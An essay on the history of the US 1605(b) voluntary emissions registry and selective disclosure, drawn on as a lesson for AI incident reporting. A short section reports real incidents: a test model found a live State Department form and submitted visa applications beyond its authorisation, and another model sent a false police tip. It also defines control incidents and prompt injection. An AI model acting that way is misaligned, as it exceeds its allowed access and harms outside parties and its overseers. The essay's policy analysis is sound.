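# What happened to voluntary greenhouse gas registries, and what it implies for AI incident reporting

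## What is a voluntary emissions registry, and why compare it with AI incident reporting?

A voluntary emissions registry is a database where companies and other organisations can report their greenhouse gas emissions, or the cuts they have made, without being legally required to. Both governments and private bodies run such registries. The American federal registry, the Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases Program, opened in the mid-1990s under the Department of Energy. It was usually called 1605(b), after the section of the Energy Policy Act of 1992 that created it. Corporations, government agencies, non-profit organisations and households could file a report each year, according to *About the 1605(b) Program*, a short guide from the Energy Information Administration, the statistical agency that ran the database.

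Companies that build advanced AI systems now face a similar choice. When one of their systems does something harmful or unauthorised, the company often knows first and largely decides what to tell the government or the public. Emissions reporting has dealt with this problem for about thirty years, through reforms, rival schemes and eventually a mandatory program. That history is a reasonable place to look for what happens when disclosure is voluntary.

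### What a registry is for

Section 1605 of the Act, headed *National Inventory and Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases (Section 1605)*, first required the Energy Information Administration to compile a national inventory, estimating the country's total emissions of each greenhouse gas. Congress gave the agency no new power to collect data, so it had to use what it could already get. Fuel statistics were good, and a tonne of a given coal gives off a fairly predictable amount of carbon dioxide when it burns. But a national total doesn't show which company emitted what, or whether anyone was trying to emit less. Subsection (b) created the registry, where companies could volunteer that information.

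Companies had reason to report voluntarily partly because the statute let them use the database "to demonstrate achieved reductions of greenhouse gases." A company that hoped to get credit for its cuts under a future climate law needed a dated record of them. The Energy Information Administration's *Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases 2000* (2002) noted that, around 2000, many members of Congress were interested in documenting companies' cuts for possible credit of this kind.

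The government had its own reasons for wanting the reports. The Energy Information Administration thought the program had taught staff at many large corporations to estimate emissions, let companies learn from each other's projects, and given officials a test database for evaluating future policies. So the registry was both a source of public information and a place where companies stored evidence in their own favour. Companies using it to store evidence had good reason to report emissions cuts but little reason to report increases.

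### The vocabulary of emissions reporting

Most of the terms are easier to follow with numbers. Suppose an imaginary power company grows and becomes somewhat more efficient between 2000 and 2004.

| | 2000 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emitted (million tonnes) | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| Electricity generated (million megawatt-hours) | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Tonnes per megawatt-hour | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Suppose also that the company rebuilt one turbine, which now saves 100,000 tonnes a year. Whether this counts as a reduction in the company's emissions depends on what the company reports and which baseline it uses.

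Entity-level reporting covers the emissions of a whole organisation. Here the company would report 10.8 million tonnes for 2004. Project-level reporting covers the effect of one chosen activity, whatever the rest of the organisation does, so the company could report only the turbine's 100,000 tonnes. The original 1605(b) guidelines allowed either.

Even a "whole organisation" could be only part of a company. In its rule revising the guidelines, the Department of Energy (2006) defined an entity as the whole or part of any legally recognised business, institution or household. It encouraged companies to report at the highest level of their corporate structure but did not require it. A single plant could report, and some did. The Energy Information Administration lists an Alcan aluminium plant among the participants for 2000. The 2006 rule also let a reporter leave small sources out of an entity-wide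 inventory if together they made up no more than 3 percent of the entity's emissions.

A baseline is the level of emissions against which a reduction is measured. The registry called it a "reference case", and the Energy Information Administration's *Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases 2004* (2006) describes two kinds. A basic reference case is the reporter's actual emissions in a past year, or their average over several years. A modified reference case is an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. The imaginary company could report an increase of 800,000 tonnes over its 2000 emissions, or a cut of 1.2 million tonnes from the 12 million it estimates it would have emitted in 2004 had it stayed as inefficient as before. Neither figure is false, but an auditor can check the 2000 emissions against old fuel records, while the 12 million is the company's own estimate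 for a hypothetical year.

Emissions intensity is emissions divided by output. The company's intensity fell by 10 percent, from 1.0 to 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, while its emissions rose by 8 percent. One can turn the fall back into tonnes by multiplying it by the later year's output:

(1.0 − 0.9) × 12 million = 1.2 million tonnes

The modified reference case gave the same number, because the estimate of 12 million tonnes assumed the emissions intensity of the year 2000. A company with many products can divide its emissions by the monetary value of its output instead of a physical quantity. Intensity also mattered politically, since President George W. Bush had set a national goal in 2002 of cutting American emissions intensity by 18 percent in ten years. Some commenters on the revised guidelines objected that a growing company could register reductions while emitting more. The Department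 of Energy agreed that many of the comments on intensity raised valid concerns, but kept intensity as the preferred method because it "avoids adverse economic impacts on entities."

Self-certification is the reporter's own statement that its report is accurate. For example, a vice-president of the power company signs a form attesting to the 10.8 million tonnes. The 1992 Act required this of everyone who reported. The 2006 rule specified who could sign, such as the chief executive or the officer responsible for environmental compliance, and required them to certify that the information was accurate, complete and consistent with earlier years.

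Verification is a check by someone other than the reporter. An auditor compares the 10.8 million tonnes with fuel invoices and meter readings, and perhaps visits a few of the plants. The 2006 rule encouraged verification but did not require it. Under that rule, the reporter could not own any part of the verifier, and the verifier could not help run the reporter's operations. Companies that paid for the check got two extra months to file.

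A desk review is an intermediate check that is easy to mistake for verification. Staff at the Energy Information Administration reviewed incoming reports for completeness, internal consistency, arithmetic and plausibility. Such a review will probably catch a company that types 108 million tonnes instead of 10.8 million, but is unlikely to catch one that leaves out a plant. The Department of Energy interpreted the statute as not authorising the agency to verify the accuracy of reports.

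### From the 1992 Act to the suspension of 1605(b)

The main dates are these.

- 1992: Congress passes the Energy Policy Act in October and gives the Department of Energy 18 months to issue reporting guidelines.
- 1994: The department issues them in October, about six months late.
- 1995: The Energy Information Administration releases the forms in July, and the first reports come in, covering 1994 and earlier years.
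- 2002: In February President Bush orders a reform of 1605(b). In the same year the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) starts Climate Leaders, a partnership in which companies inventory their emissions and set a company-wide goal for reducing them.
- 2006: The revised 1605(b) guidelines take effect in June. Large emitters that want to register reductions must now report on the whole entity.
- 2010: EPA begins collecting data under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, a mandatory scheme that followed a 2008 instruction from Congress, according to ESG Post's *US EPA extends greenhouse gas reporting deadline to October 2026*.
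- 2011: In May the Energy Information Administration suspends 1605(b). The notice, in the Energy Information Administration's *What's New* (2011), gives budget cuts as the reason.

Official documents differ on whether the registry began in 1994 or 1995. The guidelines date from 1994 and the first year of data covers 1994, but the forms date from 1995. It helps to distinguish the data year, when the emissions happened, from the year when a company reported them. The mandatory program may not last in its present form either. In September 2025, the EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 source categories (EPA, 2026).

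### AI incidents, near misses and frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws that regulate these companies set their own thresholds, so the legal definition varies.

An AI incident, in the broad sense, is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorisation. Anthropic disclosed a clear case in October 2026. It had asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a United States government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

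Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, retells this episode and sets it beside voluntary guidance published the same month by three federal agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The guidance covers AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It defines a "super intelligence control incident" (the administration's term), which is narrower than the broad sense of "incident" above. By Hoefer's account, such an incident occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and that undermines its operator's safeguards, meaning the rules and technical limits that keep the agent within its task and under human supervision. The definition doesn't require harm to outsiders, so an agent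 that breaks out of its limits inside the developer's own network still counts.

The guidance excludes cases in which an adversary is the primary cause. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them (a prompt injection), the event falls outside the definition, even if the damage is the same. A control incident is defined by its source, the AI system, and a conventional cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or its information, so one event can be both.

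A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The federal version covers events that did not become control incidents but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If Anthropic's model had tried to access the live visa form and been stopped by a network block, that would probably qualify. Near misses matter because they provide evidence about which safeguards prevent harm, and because there may be many more of them than accidents to learn from.

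Each law defines its own subset of AI incidents that must be reported, so a company can have an incident in the ordinary sense and not have to report it to anyone.

### Why the comparison is worth making

The comparison has limits because emissions are a quantity and AI incidents are events. But in both cases, a company holds information that outsiders want and chooses what to disclose.

Information about emissions comes from fuel purchases, meter readings and production figures, while information about AI incidents comes from logs of what a model did and the memories of any engineers who were watching. Another of Anthropic's October disclosures shows how much outsiders can depend on the company for this information. A model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police learned of it in early October and criticised the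 delay.

Hoefer suggests that such information could help evaluators decide what behaviour to test for, insurers learn which controls reduce risk, and courts tell a foreseeable failure from a new one. But a frank report describes what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which a plaintiff or prosecutor could use against the company. Although an emissions report seldom creates such direct legal risk, a company whose emissions are rising also has reasons to keep quiet about them.

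Three measures apply to both fields: participation, data quality and selective disclosure.

Participation is the simplest measure, since it starts with counting who reports. The count can mislead, because one large utility may emit more than hundreds of small firms combined. Coverage corrects for this by measuring the share of all relevant emitters, emissions or incidents that the reports include. For emissions, the national inventory provides the total. Nobody has a comparable total for AI incidents. Researchers can calculate what share of frontier developers publish incident reports, but without that total they can't calculate what share of incidents the reports include.

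Data quality depends on whether a report is accurate and useful to its readers. An emissions report is better if it states its baseline and uses the same method every year, and better still if an outsider has checked it. An incident report should establish when the event happened, what the system did and why. The federal guidance on AI agents calls for tamper-resistant logs, preserved evidence and an analysis of root causes. A verifier would need this material, roughly as they would need the power company's fuel invoices to check its emissions report.

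Selective disclosure means reporting favourable facts and withholding unfavourable ones, even if every reported fact is true. The imaginary power company could report excellent data on its new turbine, have an auditor confirm the 100,000 tonnes, and never mention that its total emissions rose by 800,000 tonnes. The Department of Energy acknowledged in 2006 that critics had accused the 1605(b) program of letting companies "cherry-pick" their successes while the overall record stayed obscure. An AI developer could similarly publish a thorough account of an incident that ended harmlessly and withhold one that caused harm.

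This measure is the hardest to apply because the evidence is what the company left out, and finding that takes a second source. For emissions, the source can be an entity-wide total to compare with the project, or figures the same company later has to file by law. For an AI incident, it might be someone affected, as the Philadelphia police were, or an employee who discloses it. If an incident never leaves the developer's own test environment, there may be no second source.

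## Who reported to the US 1605(b) registry, and why did it stop?

At its largest, the 1605(b) registry received about 240 reports a year. The Department of Energy then tightened the rules, and 34 reporters submitted data in the first round under the new rules. A year later the registry lost its funding. The stricter rules probably drove away some companies, but several other things went wrong at about the same time. The registry had also never covered much of the country's emissions.

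### What the first rules let companies choose

The 1992 Act required the Department of Energy to write procedures for the "accurate" reporting of each entity's emissions from 1987 to 1990 and in every later year, its annual reductions, and a total for the whole entity. Reductions could come from almost anything, including tree planting, plant closings and cuts that state or federal law already required.

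But the Act didn't define an entity or explain how to measure a reduction, and people at the department's public workshops in 1993 and 1994 disagreed about both. According to the Energy Information Administration, companies that might report wanted a "simple and flexible" system and opposed official definitions of baselines and reporting entities, which they argued would discourage companies from taking part. Others, who did not expect to report, wanted explicit rules about who was responsible for an emission, so that the reports would show verifiable, absolute cuts.

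The department mostly sided with the companies. Its 1994 guidelines made "broad participation" the main objective and encouraged comprehensive reports but didn't require them. A company could report its carbon dioxide and leave out its methane. It could report on the whole corporation, one factory or one project, and the project could be abroad if listed separately. It could choose its own baseline and method of calculation. Almost the only firm limit was that the reductions had to have actually happened since 1990, not just be planned.

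A company could even decide which emissions were its own. The guidelines accepted both direct emissions, from sources the reporter owned or leased, and indirect emissions, which the reporter partly caused but which came from someone else's sources. When a landfill captured its methane and a power plant burned it, the landfill's owner, the power plant's owner and the customer who bought the electricity could all report the project's effects, and often did. The agency allowed this because it wanted more reports. It asked reporters to label their reductions as direct or indirect, and eventually stopped publishing a total because the same tonne might be counted twice.

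Reporters could use a long form or a short form. The long form had one schedule each for the reporter's details, projects, entity-wide emissions and promises of future cuts. A company could leave the entity-wide schedule blank. The short form covered only projects, for a single year. The share of reporters using the short form fell from 32 percent for 1994 to 14 percent for 2004, which the agency attributed to companies wanting to document their reductions more thoroughly.

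An analyst read each report, software screened it for errors, staff checked the calculation methods by hand, and someone contacted the reporter about anything unclear. Beyond that, the agency relied on the reporter's own certification and on the law against false statements on federal forms. The department had considered requiring outside verification but decided against it. The Energy Information Administration later argued, reasonably, that verification achieves little without common accounting rules. An auditor could confirm how much electricity a company had bought, but had no rule for deciding whether the emissions from generating it belonged in the company's total.

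The agency then put every non-confidential report into a database that anyone could download or get on CD-ROM. In the published list for 2004, it withheld the details of only one reporter, a coal gasification company. Outsiders could therefore see nearly everything that companies reported, but not what companies chose to leave out.

### Who reported, and how much of the country they covered

The Energy Information Administration's report for 2004 has the longest run of participation figures.

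| Data year | Reporters | Of these, in electric power | Entity-level reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 108 | 95 | 40 |
| 1995 | 142 | 115 | 51 |
| 1996 | 150 | 110 | 56 |
| 1997 | 162 | 115 | 60 |
| 1998 | 207 | 110 | 76 |
| 1999 | 207 | 101 | 83 |
| 2000 | 236 | 109 | 108 |
| 2001 | 232 | 104 | 114 |
| 2002 | 234 | 99 | 119 |
| 2003 | 241 | 102 | 130 |
| 2004 | 226 | 94 | 122 |

The totals in the last two rows are slightly uncertain. The report gives the 2003 total as 234, 240 and 241 in different places, and the highest figure includes seven late filers. The 2004 total leaves out at least six reports, five that came in late and one from Tucson Electric that the agency failed to process in time.

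Power companies made up 88 percent of the reporters for 1994 and 42 percent for 2004. Their number hardly changed over the decade, partly because mergers turned several reporters into one. Nearly all the growth came from other industries, where the number of reporters rose from 13 to 132. These included carmakers, cement plants, Dow Chemical, IBM and many small businesses that burn landfill gas. Other federal programs helped recruit reporters. The managers of Climate Challenge, a voluntary Department of Energy program for electric utilities, wanted somewhere to record what participants had done, and the government strongly encouraged participants to report to the registry.

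The number of reporters overstates the number of companies, because some companies appear more than once. In the list for 2004, CommScope, a cable manufacturer, appears ten times, once for each site. National Spinning appears six times and the clothing maker M. J. Soffe four times. These three companies filed 20 of the 122 entity-level reports. American Electric Power, one of the country's largest coal-burning utilities, reported 108 separate projects but no company-wide emissions.

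Counts of projects are even more misleading, because they can count the same project many times. The Energy Information Administration's *Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases 2003* (2005) lists 460 projects that stored carbon, nearly all in forests, but 284 of these were shares that 28 utilities held in the same ten forestry projects.

Nobody had a list of American emitters, so the share that reported can't be calculated exactly. The Energy Information Administration wrote in its *Supporting Statement Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases Program Survey* (2010) that the concept of a response rate was "not really applicable" to a voluntary survey. But the share was tiny, since the country has millions of businesses and, according to the Department of Energy, only 417 organisations had ever reported by the 2004 data year. Only 226 of them reported for 2004, which suggests a fair amount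 of turnover. Some of the others had merged, and some had presumably lost interest.

For 2004, 116 entities estimated their total emissions. Their direct emissions came to 934 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about 13% of the national total of 7,122 million tonnes. Carbon dioxide equivalent is a unit that converts other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

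934 ÷ 7,122 ≈ 13 percent

After ten years of maximum flexibility, about seven-eighths of American emissions were outside any entity-level report. The remaining eighth is a lot for 116 reporters, and the comparison is a bit harsh, since the national total includes emissions from private cars and home furnaces. Another 104 reporters, nearly half of the total, had described only their projects, so the registry had no company-wide figure from them for that year.

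### The hope of credit

Some companies reported because they wanted public recognition or a record of what they had done for another voluntary program. According to the Energy Information Administration, some wanted to show that voluntary approaches work, an understandable aim if the alternative is regulation. The largest financial incentive was the possibility of credit under a future emissions law.

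The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025), a free-market advocacy group that campaigned against early credits for years, gives an example of how they would work. Four utilities emit 25 tonnes each, and a new law caps their combined emissions at 80 tonnes. Without early credits, each utility gets allowances for 20 tonnes. With them, the government sets aside 20 of the 80 allowances for companies that cut their emissions before the law took effect, and two of the utilities earn 10 each. Each of the four then gets 15 of the remaining 60. The two that cut early end up with 25 allowances each, and the other two with 15 each.

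The group meant this as an objection, because early movers gain at everyone else's expense. But it also explains why a cautious company might file a report, since without a record of early cuts it could end up with fewer allowances.

It is harder to tell whether this hope drove participation. Senator Joe Lieberman had wanted a credit scheme in the 1992 Act, but Congress adopted a registry without one. He tried again with bills in 1998 and 1999. The number of reporters rose from 162 to 207 in the reports for 1998, which came in during 1999 while the second bill was before the Senate. That rise is consistent with companies hoping for credit, but all of the net growth was outside the power industry, and recruitment through other federal programs could also explain it. In February 2002 President Bush promised "transferable credits" to companies that could show real reductions. If credit had been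 the main attraction, this promise should have brought in many more reporters, but the number stayed between 232 and 241.

The Department of Energy spent three years working out how to make the registry support credits. This was difficult because the registry was "primarily designed as a registry for claims of reductions," as Jay Hakes, who ran the Energy Information Administration, had told Congress in 1999. In March 2005, the department concluded that the 1992 Act gave it no authority to award credits. A lobbyist for the electric utilities' trade association responded at the final stakeholder meeting by asking "Where's the candy?", according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute.

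The free-market group is hardly neutral, and it takes some of the credit for the department's change of mind. But the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental organisation, had reached the same legal conclusion.

Companies didn't leave at once. Reports for 2004 were due in mid-2005, a few months after the department's finding, and 226 organisations still filed. A later Congress could decide to reward early action, and the government kept listing that possibility as a reason to report. But the department had ruled out credits under its own program just before it asked companies to do more work.

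### What the 2006 rules asked for

The revised guidelines created two levels of participation. A company could "report" its emissions or reductions, or it could "register" reductions by meeting a higher standard in return for official recognition by the department. Registration gave the company no legal right to the reductions.

To register, a large emitter needed an inventory of the whole entity's emissions and an assessment of how its net emissions had changed, so it could no longer report just one good project. Its baseline usually couldn't end before 2002. Once it started, it had to report every year. Small emitters, below 10,000 tonnes a year, could limit their reports to a single type of activity, such as running buildings or managing a forest.

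The guidelines also rated methods of estimating emissions by quality, and a registered inventory needed an average rating of at least 3.0, weighted by the quantity of emissions. For example, suppose a company used a method rated 4 for three-quarters of its emissions and a method rated 2 for the rest:

(0.75 × 4) + (0.25 × 2) = 3.5

This company would pass. The weighting lets a company use a rough method for its office heating as long as it measures its main smokestacks well.

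Companies that only wanted to report could still choose a single project or gas. But the short form disappeared, and even these companies now had to use the department's calculation methods, describe the entity, keep records and sign a more detailed certification.

Some commenters wanted the Department of Energy to give the same recognition to companies that registered and those that only reported. The department refused, because large emitters would then have had little reason to pay for a full inventory. Others wanted it to make participation compulsory, and it replied that the statute did not give it that authority. The department could therefore make registration as demanding as it liked, but companies were free not to register, or not to report at all.

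### Why so few companies came back

Companies at the 1994 workshops had warned that strict definitions would discourage them from reporting, and in March 2006 the Energy Information Administration itself wrote that a more restrictive program "could limit the number of entities reporting." What happened next seems at first to confirm these warnings.

The last reports under the old rules arrived in 2006, and the new system opened on 18 November 2009. By the end of July 2010, according to the Energy Information Administration, 52 entities had enrolled and 34 had submitted data. These totals were 77 and 85 percent below the 226 reporters for 2004.

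Going by the published lists, about half of the 52 had reported for 2004, so only a little over a tenth of the 2004 reporters came back. Exelon, General Motors and IBM were among them, but Duke Energy, Southern Company and the Tennessee Valley Authority, three very large power producers that had all filed entity-level reports for 2004, were not. The newcomers included a hospital, a newspaper and a savings bank. The list still counted sites separately, so three of the 34 submissions came from plants belonging to one cement company. The registry probably lost a large share of the emissions it had covered.

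The best evidence that the stricter rules contributed to the decline in reporting comes from the old registry, where companies could choose what to report. For 2004, 104 of the 226 reporters described only projects. They had had ten years to report on the whole entity, and most of them must have known how to do it or could have paid someone who did. A rule that reserves recognition for entity-wide reporting takes away most of what those companies were getting.

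The cost of the paperwork is a less convincing explanation. The Energy Information Administration estimated that a typical large emitter would need 60 hours per report, at $80 an hour, or $4,800 in total.

60 × $80 = $4,800

A company the size of Duke Energy wouldn't notice that cost. The estimate leaves out outside verification and any new systems a company needed, so the true cost of a first entity-wide inventory was probably higher, perhaps much higher. But companies could still report without registering, which was easier. At least six of the 52 enrollees chose starting years too early for registration, so they took that option. If the demands of registration had been the only problem, many more companies would probably have done the same.

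A simpler problem with comparing 2004 and 2010 is that the first round under the new rules didn't accept reductions. The agency wanted to check each company's starting inventory before letting it report any change, so in 2009 and 2010 it collected only base-period emissions. This made sense as accounting, because an error in the starting figure would carry through every later report. But companies had mostly come to the registry to record their reductions, and now they had to report their emissions first and come back a year later. Some may have been waiting for the second round.

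The program also had a three-year gap. In 2005 some commenters asked the department to delay the new rules or phase them in. When it issued the final rules in April 2006, the department replied that this was neither necessary nor practical, and planned to start in 2007. It then had to correct errors in its technical guidelines, and the software took two years to build. The launch slipped to autumn 2008, then to summer 2009, then to November. By then, many of the people who used to fill in the form had probably moved to other jobs. The Energy Information Administration extended its first deadline because some participants didn't know that the program had restarted. Those who did know found the software buggy and its pages slow.

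The gap also gave companies time to join other programs. In 2009 the agency published a chart comparing 1605(b) with The Climate Registry, the California Climate Action Registry, EPA's Climate Leaders and the Chicago Climate Exchange, a voluntary market in emissions allowances. A company that wanted public recognition could get it from any of these without waiting for the Department of Energy. It is unknown how many companies switched.

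Mandatory reporting arrived at the same time. EPA's rule covered facilities that emitted at least 25,000 tonnes a year, beginning with 2010 emissions, and the first reports were due in March 2011. The Energy Information Administration argued that the two programs didn't duplicate each other, because EPA wanted emissions from each facility while 1605(b) collected entity-wide emissions and reductions. That's correct, but the difference probably didn't help the voluntary program much. The staff who would have prepared a large utility's voluntary report now had a compulsory one to do, which could explain why some of the biggest power producers stayed away. It can't be the only reason, since Exelon and Constellation Energy also owned large power plants and still submitted data.

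The recession seems the weakest of these explanations. It ran from December 2007 to June 2009, so it ended before the system opened, although companies were still short of money and staff. In its notices, the agency blamed the software and the lack of awareness. A $4,800 report also seems an unlikely early target for cost-cutting, except perhaps at a small company.

A cap-and-trade bill was before Congress in 2009, so a record of early reductions should have looked more valuable than it had for years. It therefore seems unlikely that companies stopped reporting because they had given up on credits.

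These changes all came at once, in the only relaunch, so nobody can tell how many reporters each one drove away. The stricter rules probably drove away some, since many companies had avoided entity-level reporting when they had the choice. But the gap and the lack of an option to report reductions look at least as important, and a better-run agency could have avoided the gap while keeping the rules just as strict. The fall from 226 to 34 is therefore a poor estimate of how many reporters left because of the stricter rules.

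It seems clear that companies no longer cared much about the program. The department's draft rules had drawn more than 300 written comments by February 2004, but when the agency asked in March 2010 for comments on renewing the form, it received none. Some drop was inevitable, since a routine renewal is less interesting than a new rule that might bring credits, but zero is striking for a program that once had over 200 reporters.

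### Suspension, and what is left of the rules

The agency still expected 100 reporters in the next round, down from 150 in its previous estimate. It estimated that running the program would cost $665,000 a year, mostly for contractors. That is almost $20,000 for each of the 34 reporters who had submitted data, about four times what the agency thought a company spent to prepare a report.

In January 2011 the agency withdrew the online system for an overhaul and replaced it with 23 Excel workbooks, several of which didn't work properly in copies of Excel 2007 without the latest update. The second round opened on 6 April 2011 and, unlike the first, was going to accept reductions. In May the Energy Information Administration suspended the program, citing budget cuts. Companies could still send in their workbooks, but the agency would store them without reviewing them unless the program resumed.

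After a presidential order, four years of rule-writing and three years of delay, the agency stopped work before it had processed a round of reductions under the new rules. It cited only budget cuts. Low participation and the new mandatory program presumably made the registry easier to cut, though the agency mentioned neither in its notice.

The program's rules stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations after it was suspended. The Department of Energy's *Rescinding Reporting Requirements, Certification, Independent Verification, and DOE Review* (May 2025) proposed to delete four sections: the deadlines and record-keeping duties, the detailed certification statement, the encouragement of outside verification, and the government's review of reports. It would keep the methods for calculating and reporting emissions.

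Under this proposal a company could still file a report, but the rules would no longer provide for anyone to check it, even by desk review. Only a basic self-certification would remain, because the 1992 Act requires anyone who reports to certify that the information is accurate, and the department can't change a statute. The Competitive Enterprise Institute supported the proposal. It argued that the elaborate checks only made sense for a program that awarded credits, which the department had no power to do. It also worried that a future government could use the rules as a ready-made accounting system for a cap-and-trade scheme.

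A year later, on 29 May 2026, the department issued a broader rule that would have put an expiry date on 21 sets of regulations, including all of the voluntary reporting guidelines. Each set would have lapsed a year after the rule took effect unless the department extended it or otherwise dealt with it first. The department used a direct final rule, a faster procedure for uncontroversial changes, which an agency has to withdraw if it receives significant objections. It received some, including one commenter's concern that regulations could expire automatically even if the department never held the public consultations it had promised.

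The department withdrew the rule on 9 July 2026, four days before it would have taken effect. But on the same day it published the rule, it had also published an identical proposal to go through the ordinary rulemaking process if the direct final rule failed. Foley's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a law firm's account of the withdrawal, describes that proposal as still pending in July, with no timetable for a decision. If the department adopts it and lets the guidelines lapse, section 1605(b) will still direct the department to have guidelines for the registry, which stopped processing reports in 2011.

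## Were the reductions reported to 1605(b) real?

Many of the reported reductions were probably real in the limited sense that a company replaced a boiler or ran a nuclear reactor for longer, and so emitted less than it would have otherwise. But the electric utilities that reported these reductions were, as a group, increasing their emissions. The registry's rules allowed utilities to report such reductions even while their total emissions rose.

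### One utility, several true reports

Another invented utility grows more slowly than the power company in the opening section. Its emissions rise from 10.0 to 10.8 million tonnes while its output rises from 100 to 112 units. Its one efficiency project keeps emissions 0.3 million tonnes lower than they would have been without it.

| What the utility reports | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The project alone | Estimated emissions without the project | Cut of 0.3 million tonnes |
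| The whole company, per unit of output | Intensity in the first year | Fall of 3.6 percent |
| The whole company, in tonnes | Emissions in the first year | Rise of 0.8 million tonnes |
| The whole company, in tonnes | First year's intensity at today's output | Cut of 0.4 million tonnes |

The fall in intensity is from 0.1 tonnes (10.0 ÷ 100) to about 0.0964 (10.8 ÷ 112), counting both in millions of tonnes per unit. The last row turns that fall back into tonnes:

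(0.1 × 112) − 10.8 = 0.4 million tonnes

All four results are accurate. The last one covers the whole company and still shows a cut, so requiring entity-level reporting would not have been enough to reveal the increase. The registry would also have had to fix the baseline.

It did neither and left both choices to the company. In the program's original guidelines, *Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases under Section 1605(b)* (1994), the Department of Energy even suggested multiplying an old emissions rate by current output, as in the last row, as one way to adjust for growth.

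The guidelines used fictional companies as examples. Rarotonga Coconut Cream, a small food plant in Hawaii, reports only on its new generator, because estimating all its emissions back to 1987 would cost too much. Illinois-Ohio Unlimited, a utility with rising demand, builds solar panels and measures their effect against a hypothetical baseline, but it also reports its total emissions for every year from 1987. The department warned that readers would find a reduction less credible without such a total.

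Companies mostly chose hypothetical baselines. According to the Energy Information Administration, reporters measured 99.8 percent of their direct project reductions for 2004 this way. For 2000, they had measured about a sixth of them, 35 of 211 million tonnes, against past emissions. Most of the later drop in the amount measured against past emissions came in a single year, from 38 million tonnes for 2001 to 8 million for 2002, so a few large reporters probably changed their method or left.

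The 99.8 percent looks worse than it is, because a project is often a new activity and there may be no past emissions to compare it with. Whole companies usually do have past emissions. But Hakes (1999) told a House subcommittee in *The Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases Program* that only 11 of the 56 organisations with entity-level reports for 1997 had claimed reductions from a historical baseline. Some of the others may have had good reasons, such as a merger that made the old figures useless, but it seems unlikely that most of them did.

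### Comparing the reports with fuel records

If a company had reported only a project, the registry alone didn't show what was happening to its total emissions. For electric utilities, however, there was a second source, the detailed fuel data they had to file with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the agency that regulates interstate electricity sales, whether or not they took part in 1605(b).

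Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the reductions that utilities reported with the actual changes in their emissions. They also looked at utilities that never joined the registry. An early version of the study covered eight years of reports and measured changes from 1995.

Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, set out the emissions calculation in a follow-up limited to participants. They took the energy content of each fuel a utility burned, multiplied it by the fuel's carbon content, and multiplied the result by 3.7 to convert carbon into carbon dioxide. A large coal plant might burn about 0.1 quadrillion British thermal units (Btu) of coal in a year. Coal contains 25.97 million tonnes of carbon per quadrillion Btu, so the plant's emissions would be:

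0.1 × 25.97 × 3.7 ≈ 9.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide

The same amount of energy from natural gas would give 5.4 million tonnes. This method works because power plants at the time had no practical way to capture carbon, so the carbon in the fuel went out through the chimney. Kim and Lyon preferred it to chimney monitors, which the Natural Resources Defense Council had found could read 10 to 30 percent too high. Where fuel data were missing, they used scaled-down monitor readings.

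The fuel filings are also more trustworthy than the registry's reports. A corporate officer must sign them, an independent accountant must certify them, and the officer can face significant penalties if they are wrong. Registry participants certified their own reports.

Kim and Lyon's main finding was that participants as a group increased their emissions over time while reporting reductions. They called this "highly selective reporting." Non-participants reduced their emissions. Joining the registry had no significant effect on how a company's carbon intensity changed.

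Participants tended to be large companies under strong regulatory pressure. Utilities facing more pressure from environmental groups were less likely to join. Kim and Lyon took this as a sign that these groups saw the program as greenwash, publicity that makes a company look cleaner than it is.

The study is better known for the claim that emissions were rising at about 60 percent of participating companies, which appears in *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), a University of Michigan press release about the early version. The underlying count is 323 of 550 reports, or 59 percent. A company that reported every year could be counted several times, so the figure is a share of reports rather than companies.

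One early finding also reversed. In 2007 the researchers thought participants were more likely to come from states with many members of environmental groups. In the published article, pressure from such groups made participation less likely. In the article's manuscript, *Strategic Environmental Disclosure*, Kim and Lyon (2010) credited comments from the journal's editor and two referees with "substantial improvements," so the later result is presumably the better one. Still, a finding that reversed between versions deserves less confidence than the contrast between participants and non-participants, which appears in both.

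The follow-up gives a more mixed picture of individual companies. It covers 54 investor-owned utilities from 1995 to 2003, with 396 yearly observations. For each one, Kim and Lyon calculated the gap between the reported reduction R and the actual reduction A, as a share of the reported one:

(R − A) ÷ R

The result is zero if the two match, positive if the company overstated its reduction and negative if it understated it. Suppose the invented utility reports its 0.3 million tonnes. Its actual "reduction" is −0.8, because its emissions rose:

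(0.3 − (−0.8)) ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.7, or about 370 percent

Most of the real utilities were far from this. The median was 5.5 percent, and the most common values were around zero. Many companies overstated their reductions, and many understated them.

This result can fit with the finding that participants' total emissions rose, since a few very large utilities can outweigh many small ones. It is harder to reconcile with the 2007 count, because a company that reports a reduction while its emissions rise always scores above 100 percent on this measure. If 59 percent of reports came from such companies, the median should also have been above 100 percent. The two analyses used different samples and may have measured emissions changes from different years. Until someone explains the difference, it's safer to rely on the result for participants as a group than on any figure for the share of companies that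 misled the public.

### What the comparison shows about cause

Participants tended to face growing demand for electricity, while non-participants were more likely to be shrinking. A utility with more customers will usually burn more fuel whether or not it reports to the Department of Energy, so it would be a mistake to conclude that joining the registry made companies emit more.

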